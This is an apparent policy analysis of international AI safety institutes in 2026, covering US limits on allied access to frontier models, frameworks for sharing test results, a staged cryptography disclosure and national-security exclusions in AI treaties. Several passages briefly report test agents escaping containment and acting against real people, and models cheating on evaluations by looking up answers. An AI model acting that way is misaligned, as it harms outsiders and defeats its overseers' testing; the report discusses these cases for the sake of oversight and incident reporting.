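The EU had been trying to get a Mythos model since the spring. Anthropic offered it access in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the directive ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The think tank presumed in early July that the EU would get its access back, but this didn't happen until September.

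On 10 September, Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. He credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". The New Indian Express also quotes him as saying that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Regnier spoke on the record, unlike the British and American officials who discussed the September request, and did not publicly complain about the delay.

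ENISA got access to Mythos 5 three months after its launch, ten weeks after the export controls ended and nine days after Mythos 5.1 superseded it. Bloomberg reported that the agency still lacked access to the newer model. The British institute estimated that open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up on cyber tasks. If that holds for Mythos 5, the three-month wait used up between two-fifths and three-quarters of the time European defenders had to prepare.

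ENISA, the EU agency that helps protect European networks, was asking for a model that was already finished, while the British institute wanted to examine a model that the developer could still change. A delay of a few weeks leaves ENISA with less time to prepare, but it can defeat the whole purpose of the British institute's test.

European law does not seem to have decided the matter either. The Commission could enforce the AI Act by then, but Regnier described an agreement with the company and did not mention a legal demand. Such powers may make a reluctant developer more willing to negotiate, but Anthropic had first offered access in June, two months before the Commission could use them.

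### Three explanations

The administration has given one explanation for the September request, which is that it wanted to secure American systems first. Critics and commentators have suggested that it was protecting the country's technological lead, or using access as leverage over its partners. The three explanations lead one to expect different things:

| Explanation | How long foreigners wait | Who waits | What ends the wait |
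|---|---|---|---|
| Securing American systems | Days or weeks | Everyone abroad, including allies | American testers finish and defenders repair what they found |
| Protecting a technological lead | As long as the model is ahead | Above all rivals, and anyone who might pass technology to them | The model becomes outdated |
| Leverage over partners | Until the partner gives way | Partners from whom Washington wants something | A concession |

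Much of the timing fits the wish to secure American systems. When Mythos 5 became available again, American organisations got it first. Mythos 5.1 also went first to Americans, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to include foreign partners as quickly as possible. The June executive order had already provided for a head start of up to 30 days, during which testers could learn which weaknesses a model exploits best and warn American banks and power companies. Officials might also have worried about leaks from a foreign tester, especially one whose own test agents had acted against real people and organisations in July.

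But excluding the British institute was unlikely to make anyone more secure. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considered it more capable overall than its American counterpart and called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". If he was right about the two institutes, American officials were refusing the more capable one's help in finding dangers that also threatened the United States. And if the request did cover Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, British testers had to wait for models that the companies were about to sell to the public, which would give far more people a chance to misuse them than testing in London would.

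The American review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), so an attacker could use an open-weight model that no American official had reviewed. This gap matters less as long as open models are some months behind closed ones.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, favours the explanation based on America's lead, writing that Washington increasingly treats this lead as a security asset. A British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could therefore look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The administration official's remark about American companies is consistent with this explanation, and Chatham House lists anxiety about China's access to the best models among Washington's motives.

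This account does not easily explain why the restrictions were so short. The United States was still well ahead on 1 July, when Fable 5 went back on sale around the world. A rival can learn a good deal about how to copy a model by using it, and a paying customer abroad can do that as easily as a British official. Britain also has no large developer that would benefit from a test. Cutting off foreign users without warning also works against the administration's aim of having other countries rely on American AI.

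If CNBC was right that officials had a say over the lists of partners, a desire for leverage would explain why they wanted it. Members of the G7 had also been discussing a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models, which would give whoever controlled access something to bargain with. Preston Byrne, a lawyer who took the American side, wrote that Britain might get software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its regulation of online speech. But Byrne was speaking for himself. The official who talked to Politico did not ask Britain for anything, and no British concession appears in the reports of the October reversal.

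The choice of Britain is also hard to explain as an attempt to win concessions on regulation. The administration would have had more to gain from pressing the EU, which can fine American AI companies and order them to withdraw models, yet ENISA received Mythos 5 in the same month that Britain's trouble became public. The clearest case of leverage in 2026 was over Anthropic, which got its models back after promising the government more access. According to Chatham House, the company was also in a legal battle with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain. That dispute may have made the June directive harsher, but it cannot explain the requests to OpenAI.

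The aim of securing American systems first best explains the order in which people got access. It explains less well why officials singled out a friendly testing body in September. That decision may have owed more to the idea that the United States should be the first to examine American companies' models. People in the administration may have had different motives. Chatham House saw competing aims and a volatile policy, which would also explain two reversals in four months.

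Future access to Anthropic's models will help to settle the question. If the American review lasts no more than 30 days and began by the time of the launch, the head start on Mythos 5.1 ended by 1 October. If the British institute still had no access in December, the need to secure American systems would be a difficult explanation to defend. However, outsiders cannot check the timetable because, as the AI Now Institute pointed out, only the participating companies know the details of the review.

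### What Britain's agreements could not guarantee

The American government has no part in the British institute's voluntary agreements with developers, but in 2026 it was able to interrupt them. It did so in June with an order that Anthropic had to obey, and in September apparently with only a request. The legal difference mattered little in practice to the British testers. Anthropic had strong reasons to agree to the request, since it had lost its two best models for 18 days and needed official goodwill to add foreign partners to Glasswing.

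A close alliance did not protect them either. Britain and the United States share intelligence, and their institutes have tested models together, but the June directive treated a British official like any other foreigner, and the September request was aimed at the British institute in particular. Britain's success may have made it more exposed, because it had regular early access to these models that Washington could ask a company to suspend, while officials in Nairobi or Singapore did not. The alliance may have helped bring about the October reversal, but no public account credits British diplomacy with it.

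Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law requiring such testing would have been more useful in September than in June. Washington's request in September was informal, so Anthropic could have answered that British law left it no choice. The American export control in June would have conflicted with the British law, as it would with the EU's AI Act.

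McBride went further and called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The December tests of OpenAI's models weaken that prediction, because the institute still had special access to one leading developer's newest model nearly three months later, though this does not mean the access is secure. Chatham House objected that cutting off allies and their institutes leaves the United States no better prepared for a crisis that crosses borders, such as a financial crash set off by AI, because it weakens the evidence and trust that governments would then need. American officials would have to weigh that harm against the value they place on a few weeks' head start.

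## What institutes can share and what they have shared

An institute that gets to test a model still has to decide what to tell its partners. Thurnherr classifies the information held by the British and American institutes according to how safely they can share it with the Network. Bucknall and colleagues rate areas of research by how safely rival states can work on them together. Thurnherr co-wrote the second paper, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between papers with no author in common.

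### Sorting information among partners

In Thurnherr's procedure, an institute first identifies information that seems worth sharing because it could build trust, add to partners' capacity or bring them closer to a common view of the risks. The institute then asks whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities research or harm national security.

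If either answer is yes, the institute withholds the information from the Network for now, though it may still share it with a particular ally it trusts. If both answers are no, it shares the information with the whole Network by default. Otherwise, at least one answer is unclear, and the institute decides case by case, according to its own government's priorities.

| Decision | Examples |
|---|---|
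| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute, research plans, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Unfinished safety research, forecasts and risk estimates, detailed evaluation methods, test results for models already on the market |
| Withhold from the Network | Test results for unreleased models, access to those models, developers' trade secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

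Sharing standards also helps the institute that wrote them. If foreign institutes test models in a similar way, American developers face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. An agreed definition of an AI incident would have to specify how much damage counts and what it means for an AI system to cause it. Such a definition would make it easier for governments to build an international reporting system later.

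Telling a single ally keeps the risk of a leak low, but under this procedure an institute considers benefits only at the start. Suppose the British institute finds that a model due for release next week can disable hospital networks. Because the model is unreleased, the institute would keep the finding from the Network however badly hospitals in Kenya needed the warning. If the institute instead weighed the benefit against the expected harm, it might share at least a short warning without the details.

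Thurnherr calls the framework provisional and wants later researchers to split its broad categories, since results on one topic can be far more sensitive than results on another. She also expects it to become outdated quickly, because Britain and the United States could lose their information advantage and countries could join or leave the Network.

She lists three further problems that the procedure does not address. Preparing information for partners takes staff time. A strategy is harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it. Institutes that share everything may also stop checking each other. If all ten members use the same flawed test, none of them has an independent result that would reveal the flaw.

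### Rating research among rivals

Bucknall and colleagues assess whether joint work in each research area would advance the most capable models, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. They consider verification mechanisms and shared protocols easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | What limits the risk | What could still go wrong |
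|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | The parties check claims they already know about | Inspectors see more than they should, or a partner builds in a way to cheat |
| Shared protocols | The parties write down what they all know | A state or company pushes rules that favour it |
| Infrastructure | Some testing software reveals nothing sensitive | A partner uses shared computers to build something harmful |
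| Evaluations | The parties can choose harmless subjects | A partner learns how to get more out of its own models |

A verification mechanism is a technical way to confirm a claim, such as one about how much computing power a company used to train a model. The checker needs to learn only whether the claim is true. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still notice how its owner protects it. A partner could also hide a flaw in the mechanism that would let it fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these mechanisms in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

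Protocols are written procedures and best practices. The parties can draft them without access to each other's models, and if they stick to established knowledge, they learn little that could help them catch up. The danger is mostly political. The paper describes Chinese actors using trade rules to impose international standards that suited them on foreign companies, though it treats such misuse as the exception.

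In both areas the parties can limit themselves to knowledge they already share, which is harder with infrastructure and evaluations. A computing cluster for safety research can also be used to train a harmful model. Joint tests may give a partner privileged access to the model and the testing systems, and a good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress.

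Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in some cooperation between rivals on infrastructure and evaluations, including joint work on how to test models for false or biased content and sharing general testing software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. They leave the benefits of each area for later research, so cooperation in a low-risk area could turn out to achieve little.

Thurnherr's scheme would help an institute decide whether to send Japan a finished result, while Bucknall's would help a government decide whether its researchers should start a project with China. A single research area can contain items from all three of Thurnherr's groups. Evaluation, for instance, includes standards that an institute can give to anyone, methods that need closer review, and results for unreleased models. Cooperation on evaluation can therefore be difficult between rivals even though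 it produces plenty that partners can safely exchange.

### Hard cases

Suppose an institute wants to share a model's score on a set of hacking tasks with its partners, but not the tasks themselves or how it prompted the model. Under Thurnherr's scheme, it would withhold the score from the Network before the model's release and decide case by case afterwards whether to share it. Bucknall and colleagues would be wary of rivals working together on the test itself, but the score alone would reveal very little about the test.

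A score on its own is also hard to interpret. The Canadian institute wrote advice on reporting for the Network, which the government department ISED published as *What information should AI evaluators share?* It gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On similar questions, the model's expected score could plausibly be between 74 and 89 percent. Claude Mythos Preview took over the British institute's simulated network in three attempts out of ten, and the same kind of calculation gives a range of about 11 to 60 percent. A partner that saw only "30 percent" might be far too confident that a later model was more capable because it succeeded in five attempts out of ten.

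The Canadian advice is for testers to keep dangerous questions secret but explain how they wrote and validated them, perhaps with a few invented examples. Testers should also report the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the result and their relationship with the developer. Most of this information would be useless to an attacker.

Thurnherr's two questions do not cover another reason to keep test questions private. If developers train a later model on published questions, the model may do well because it has seen the answers. Even harmless science questions could lose their value this way, without a security breach or the leak of any company's secret. ISED recommends holding back a large share of each test and suggests that impartial bodies, including the Network's members, keep that share.

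An elicitation technique is harder to share. Thurnherr would have institutes decide case by case whether to share detailed evaluation methods. But if a technique reliably makes models carry out cyberattacks, a leak would clearly harm security, so an institute following her procedure would withhold it. Her categories and her procedure conflict here because the category is too broad, which is the problem she wants others to fix.

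Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a harmless-sounding instruction, "think step by step." It improved language models' performance on many tasks, and developers have since built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A rival that learned it from a joint safety project could have used it to improve its own models the same day. Keeping it secret would no longer achieve anything because it is now widely known.

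The Canadian institute is more willing to share techniques than either paper. It suggests that testers could securely send their methods for getting around safeguards to bodies with an established role in safety, including developers and the Network's members. The public would get a general description that doesn't amount to a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". The developer has the strongest claim to the details because it can repair the model, but a partner institute that runs similar tests without those details might declare a dangerous model safe.

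In reports of containment failures, where a model gets out of its test environment or acts on outside systems without permission, it is easier to separate what can be shared from what cannot. Thurnherr would share the definition of an incident with everyone but withhold detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, because they could show a thief how to steal a model. She says institutes could share less detailed versions. Bucknall and colleagues say rivals could develop standards for reporting incidents together. They add that these standards must specify who receives what information, and that incidents the press never hears about may be important for estimating risk.

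A report describing a security hole is dangerous while the hole is open, but once the hole is fixed, the report is mainly useful for other testers to learn from, including testers in a rival country, whose agents could attack anyone if they escaped. The British institute was able to publish how its agents had acted against outsiders in July 2026, and which precautions it had lacked, without showing readers how to break into a system.

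On 13 October, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) proposed making such reports compulsory. Its 420 signatories, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, want an international body to set best practices for alignment and containment, and to record and track containment failures. Organisations would have to report such security incidents to the body, which would eventually publish them. Meanwhile, they want anyone developing or testing a model capable of cyberattacks to keep it disconnected from the internet by default.

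Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) notes that six American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had signed a White House accord a month earlier, promising voluntary safety measures with no formal way to enforce them. The researchers, who made their call in a letter, considered voluntary commitments insufficient. A few days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

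Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign the letter. According to Reuters, he has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to humanity's existence. Even if he is right, a register could still help, because engineers can learn from each other's failures. The signatories accept that stronger test environments could have prevented these incidents.

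Publishing "eventually" would give organisations time to fix a hole before the public learned of it. The new body would still hold details of unfixed holes, and rival governments might not trust it with that information. The letter sets no deadline for publication and does not explain who could compel an unwilling company or government institute to report.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

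In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and two governments released information in stages about dangerous weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had promptly told the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026).

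The National Security Agency gave the first public warning on 2 December, mentioning discoveries that affected cryptographic systems in use but giving no details. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse called it new and valid but would not identify the algorithms. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he referred journalists to the Americans.

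The companies also said publicly that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had expected to move to those standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. They will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

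This is close to what Thurnherr's procedure would recommend. A leak of the methods could clearly harm security, so the Americans told Britain, a trusted ally, and kept the details from everyone else. But the information went through cyber agencies that already exchanged intelligence, and the Network had no visible role.

The staged disclosure worked because people could act on the warning without knowing the method. A bank can switch to the new standards without learning how to break the old ones, but a tester who hears only that a better elicitation technique exists cannot take an equivalent step.

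The secrecy still prevents organisations that don't know which algorithms are weak from deciding for themselves which systems to replace first. They have to follow the order the National Security Agency recommends. The secrecy may not last long either. Anthropic acknowledges that labs outside the United States also do such research. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, so another developer may well find some too.

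On 30 November, Anthropic had published other cryptographic research, a theoretical quantum attack on the standards meant to replace today's encryption. Whitehouse said that work was "not in the same ballpark" as the secret discovery. A single rule for all research on breaking codes would not have let Anthropic publish one result and withhold the other in the same week.

### What the institutes have tested together

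The British and American institutes began testing models jointly in 2024, after signing a memorandum of understanding, according to the AI Security Institute's early description of its work. In one test, they examined OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, before its release, and they published a technical report on it that December. Thurnherr would withhold access to unreleased models from the Network, but her framework allows close allies to share it, as these two did. The test is two years old, however, so it is weak evidence of what American officials would permit now.

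The Network has run three joint exercises with a wider group.

| Date | Subject | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | An open model, Llama 3.1 405B | Members including Britain and the United States |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Every member except the United States |
| July 2025 | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Every member except the United States |

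The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its pilot on a model from the American company Meta that anyone could download, so members did not need a developer's permission and could not leak an unreleased product. They tested it with the evaluation tools Inspect and Moonshot. They wanted to compare their testing methods, so the main findings concerned method, and the Network did not claim new safety results.

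Singapore, Japan and Britain led the language exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. Bucknall and colleagues consider multilingual testing an especially useful subject for global cooperation, because good tests need people who know each language and culture. It also gives smaller institutes something to offer. An institute in Nairobi, for example, may have no early access to American models, but it can judge a chatbot's answers in Swahili better than one in London can. Singapore AISI then published a report on the exercise's methods and findings, which it hoped would lead to a common approach to multilingual safety testing at scale.

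*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, records that the same three countries led the exercise on agents. The subject was more sensitive because it included cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute said the goal was to advance the science of agent evaluations and work towards common best practices. The focus was again on methods rather than a joint verdict on whether a particular model was safe.

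The United States is missing from the participant lists for the last two exercises, and the lists give no reason. It had taken part in the pilot, and it later helped to agree the practices that NIST published for the Network. It may have been willing to agree practices with nine partners but not to test models with them, which would fit the distinction Bucknall and colleagues draw between protocols and evaluations. A shortage of staff or a change of priorities under a new administration could also explain its absence.

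### The best-practice document

The Network, which abbreviates its new name to NAAIMES, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests in which software grades the answers, often with the help of another language model. It is for outside evaluators who use tests that others built.

Its most detailed advice on elicitation is about how testers can avoid fooling themselves. If they keep adjusting a prompt until a model does well on certain questions, the prompt may suit only those questions. They should therefore divide the questions into separate groups. With 100 questions, they might use 3 to explore how the model behaves, 75 to tune the prompts and settings, and the remaining 22 for the score they report. They should not look at those 22 until they have finished tuning. The percentages are a rule of thumb,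 and the size of each group matters more.

NAAIMES also advises testers to keep full logs and to record the model's version, the company serving it, every relevant setting, whether the safeguards were on, and any attempt to get around them. A partner that received these records could tell whether a low score reflected the model or the test. But the advice covers record-keeping and doesn't give anyone a right to see the records.

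This advice would not help an attacker much, because developers already know how to tune a prompt on one set of questions and check it on another. It falls among the standards that Thurnherr would share by default and the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues recommend to rivals, so in this respect practice closely matches both schemes.

The document leaves out many of the tests most relevant to dangerous capabilities, including red-teaming, tests of agents, assessments that need specialist knowledge, and uplift studies, which measure whether a model makes people better at a task than they would be with, say, an internet search. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. NAAIMES chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first. It directs readers to public guidance on several of the omitted subjects, so secrecy need not be the reason for leaving them out.

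The Network left the design of secure test environments for agents to other publications. The document advises testers to switch off internet access where it isn't essential, because models sometimes cheat by looking up the answers. In the same month, agents that the British institute had deliberately left online acted against real people and organisations, which made the omission of agents look more serious. According to the AI Security Institute, members will now pay particular attention to agents as they agree further best practices.

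### What the public record leaves out

The record fits the schemes well for both the least and the most sensitive material. Institutes have shared software and written standards widely, and the two clearest cases of sharing something highly sensitive, the o1 test and the cryptography briefing, were both between Britain and the United States. But institutes publish only what they consider safe to publish, so the public record would probably consist mostly of methods, as it does, whether they shared a great deal in private or almost nothing.

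The case-by-case group is the hardest for outsiders to observe. If the American institute sent Japan its detailed results for a model already on the market, neither side would have to announce it. If it refused, Japan would have little to gain by complaining in public. Outsiders cannot tell how often institutes ask each other for such results, how often they get them, or whether a partner's finding has ever changed a decision about a model.

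In 2026 the Australian Government announced a memorandum with Britain under which the two countries plan to conduct joint research and share information on emerging capabilities and risks, as well as testing practices. Information on new capabilities could well include results that need a case-by-case decision, but the announcement describes future cooperation and does not show that either side has sent the other a result. Australia's Department of Industry says Australia also has memorandums with frontier developers, so it may be able to ask a company directly for what Britain cannot pass on.

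Before the Network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised it to choose urgent work that suited the institutes' skills and in which members would achieve more together than separately. The language exercise meets the last condition best, since no single institute could have done it well. The paper particularly recommended agreeing on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage dangerous capabilities. The Network's first best-practice document instead covered how to run automated tests, which is less contentious and further removed from any decision to release a model.

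Institutes could make the public record of what they share more informative without publishing any secret results. Each could report annually how many requests it received from partners, how many it granted, and whether a developer, a security agency or its own government blocked the rest.

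## How agreements set areas apart

Governments often decide in advance what they will refuse to share by excluding certain subjects or partners from an agreement. An official who later turns down a request can point to the text. Governments have five common ways of writing these exclusions.

| Method | Example | Who draws the line | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion clause, which places a subject outside the agreement | Defence, in the Council of Europe's AI convention | The negotiators | Other parties, or a court if it has jurisdiction |
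| Self-judging exception, which a state invokes on its own assessment of its security | The security exception in world trade law | Each state, when it needs the exception | Other parties, within narrow limits |
| Limited membership | The Network | The existing members | Members who want to admit someone; outsiders have no procedure |
| Separate restricted channel | The British-American memorandum of 2024 | The governments that use it | Hardly anyone, since outsiders rarely know what passes through it |
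| Division of work inside one institute | Classified and unclassified testing in the United States | The institute and its government | Its own legislature, courts and staff, but not a foreign partner |

An exclusion clause keeps a subject outside an agreement from the start. Under a self-judging exception, the agreement covers the subject until a state decides for itself that its security requires an exemption. The state has to invoke the exception, so its partners at least learn that it has done so.

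An institute can divide its own work without negotiation. The American institute lists unclassified evaluations among its tasks, and its agreements with developers also allow classified testing. It can send a partner a report on the unclassified work without disclosing the rest. But if the report is thin, the partner cannot tell whether the testing was quick or whether it was thorough and the best parts were classified.

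### Four exclusions compared

The broadest rule in the European Union concerns national security in general rather than AI. Article 4(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". So the European Commission, which represents the EU in the Network, cannot promise that a German or Italian intelligence service will contribute anything. France has its own seat and can speak for its security agencies.

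The EU AI Act builds on that rule. Article 2(3), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, has two parts. One leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, even if a state entrusts the work to a company. The other excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone markets or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". *Recital 24*, in the Act's preamble, justifies the military exclusion by citing Article 4(2) of the treaty and the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law.

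The word "exclusively" makes this exclusion fairly narrow. It covers a hacking tool that an intelligence agency builds for itself, but not a model offered to both banks and intelligence agencies. The exclusion also depends on what a system is used for, not the harm it could do. A public chatbot that might help a terrorist stays under the Act, even though terrorism threatens national security, so the AI Office can ask its developer about chemical weapons.

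The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has 46 member states. The AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius has three limits in Article 3:

- **National security:** a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions.
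- **Research:** the convention does not cover research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **Defence:** matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention".

A party may choose to apply the convention to its security work, but not to defence. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters took the wording on defence from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from all of the organisation's work.

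The research limit matters most to institutes that test unreleased models, but it does not affect Article 25(2), under which parties "shall, as appropriate" exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The article expressly includes risks that arise in research. A government that found such a risk in an unreleased model might therefore have to tell the other parties, if it considered this appropriate and did not treat the matter as one of national security.

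For now it has no such duty, because the convention is not in force. Entry into force requires five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, but only the EU had ratified the convention.

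The UN General Assembly used a simpler formula when it set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, limiting the panel to the non-military domain. If those words carry their ordinary meaning, the panel can study how criminals or terrorists might use a model, but not how an army might.

| Provision | What it leaves out | What stays in | Who can contest the boundary |
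|---|---|---|---|
| EU treaty, Article 4(2) | EU responsibility for national security | EU rules for companies and markets | The EU's Court of Justice |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems with exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | Systems with mixed purposes | The Commission, national authorities and the Court |
| AI convention, Article 3 | Defence, most research, and security work that a party leaves out | Other uses of the same systems, and ordinary policing | Other parties, by negotiation |
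| UN panel's mandate | The military domain | Everything civilian, including crime | The General Assembly |

The convention's security clause excludes more than the AI Act's, because "related to" is much broader than "exclusively". If a government tests a model's hacking ability to help both banks and its intelligence service, the test relates to national security, so a party could leave it outside the convention. The AI Act's exclusion would not apply, because the test does not serve national security exclusively. The UN limit is the narrowest in subject because it covers only military work, and much security work is not military.

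The Court of Justice can also narrow the exclusions that member states write into EU law. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, describes a long dispute between the Court and the member states. In a 2020 case brought by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the Court held that the national security exception covers only what the state does by itself. The Court can review duties that a government imposes on private companies in a field where EU law applies. The AI Act's national security exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so Vogiatzoglou argues that it may conflict with the ruling, and that the ruling would prevail if it did.

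This could matter a good deal for AI testing, because the model nearly always belongs to a company. If a member state ordered a developer to hand over a model on security grounds, the developer could argue that EU law still applied. But a court can rule on this only if someone brings a case. Until then, the Commission and national authorities have to enforce the boundary, and they may do so differently from country to country.

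### Reviewing a self-judging exception

The best-known test of a self-judging exception comes from trade law. In the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, *Article XXI Security Exceptions* has a separate rule for information. Under paragraph (a), no state has to provide information if it considers disclosure "contrary to its essential security interests". Under paragraph (b), a state may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or if the state takes it during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

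After its relations with Ukraine collapsed in 2014, Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It banned some and made others enter from Belarus, with identification seals and registration cards. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Russia answered that it alone could judge its security needs. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed that the WTO could not review them, calling national security issues "political matters not susceptible for review" (quoted in Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*).

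The WTO panel rejected that argument in April 2019, and Russia won anyway. According to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, this was the first WTO report to discuss the exception. The panel split the question into parts and gave the state a different amount of freedom in each:

1. Whether there was a war or emergency, and whether Russia acted during it, was for the panel to determine objectively.
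2. Which of its security interests were essential was for Russia to decide, in good faith.
3. Whether the restrictions were necessary was also for Russia to decide, as long as they had a plausible connection with those interests.

The exception is therefore not "totally 'self-judging'", as the panel put it in a passage quoted in the commentary *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019). The panel found support in the 1947 negotiations, where a Dutch delegate worried that a country might use the exception to protect its farmers by arguing that it needed its own food in an emergency. The American delegate replied that states needed some latitude, but that the drafters had tried to stop them from passing off commercial measures as security. Seventy years later, American lawyers argued for much more latitude.

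The ruling is less useful to other states when the dispute is about information. The panel could check for an emergency because paragraph (b) lists the circumstances it covers and the conflict between Russia and Ukraine was public knowledge. Paragraph (a) has no such list, so a state that refused to hand over a test result under similar wording would only have to consider disclosure harmful, and the panel did not decide how far anyone could review that judgment. A panel might still ask whether the state had acted in good faith, but the evidence would often be the information the state was withholding.

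An order such as the American export control of June 2026 would be easier to examine than a refusal to disclose, because it is an action. Access to a model over the internet looks more like a service than a good, but Akin Gump notes that the WTO agreement on services has an equivalent exception. If a government brought a case, the United States would have to identify one of the circumstances listed in the exception, and a gap in a chatbot's safeguards may not qualify as an emergency in international relations.

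Negotiators could make an exception in an agreement between institutes reviewable by copying the structure of paragraph (b). For example, members might have to report every dangerous capability they find unless they consider disclosure harmful *and* the information either is already classified or would reveal how to carry out an attack. An independent reviewer with the right clearance could check the second condition without judging the state's view of its own security. Governments have not agreed to anything like this in the Network.

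### "As appropriate"

The commitments of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes are looser than a security exception. A state that relies on the GATT's security exception has to say that its security is at stake, but a Network member can decide that sharing is not "appropriate" without giving a reason. It can therefore hold back a result to protect a company's sales or to avoid an awkward conversation. The Network also promised to act only "in line with our mandates", which governments can change.

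The Seoul statement, which the members built on, was no firmer. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the statement set no specific goals or mechanisms. The statement suggested that cooperation "may include" coordinating research, sharing information, and exchanging or jointly developing evaluations.

One advantage of vague wording over a formal exclusion is that no member has to declare topics like biological weapons or cyberattacks off limits, so two members that trust each other can cooperate on them without amending the agreement.

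### The British-American memorandum

The United States and Britain created a separate channel in April 2024, when they signed a memorandum of understanding on close collaboration between their institutes. According to CSIS, the United States set up a dialogue with the EU AI Office at about the same time to jointly develop evaluation tools, and Britain formed partnerships with Canada and France. Bilateral arrangements like these suit sensitive work because each side knows who will see the material. The clearest public result is the joint test of OpenAI's o1 by the American and British institutes.

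The memorandum's current status is uncertain. Both governments that signed it have left office, and their successors have renamed the institutes and changed what they work on. The institutes still have contact through the Network, but this does not show that they are using the memorandum. The events of autumn 2026 do not show that it has lapsed either, because the White House office that reportedly wanted British testers to wait made its request to Anthropic and OpenAI, which did not require withdrawing from any agreement.

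This was a weakness in the arrangement from the start. Two institutes can agree to share what they have, but they cannot guarantee that companies will keep supplying models or that another part of government will not intervene. A memorandum also normally records intentions rather than enforceable duties. Britain could object in Washington, and perhaps did, but there was no panel to rule on its complaint.

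*Safer together*, an article by the non-profit The Future Society, gave a similar warning before the Network first met in November 2024. It favoured letting institutes specialise and recognise each other's evaluations, so that a developer would not have to repeat the same test in ten countries. But it added that relying too heavily on a partner in a critical area could be very damaging if political changes ended the cooperation.

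### From "safety" to "measurement"

Governments can also set an area apart by choosing a narrower common subject. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) traces a change of direction to the Paris summit of February 2025, where JD Vance said that fretting over safety would not win the future of AI. Britain renamed its institute within days to reflect a focus on national security, and the United States renamed its own in June to emphasize standards and innovation. By then the two institutes that had led the Network described their work differently from each other and from most of their partners.

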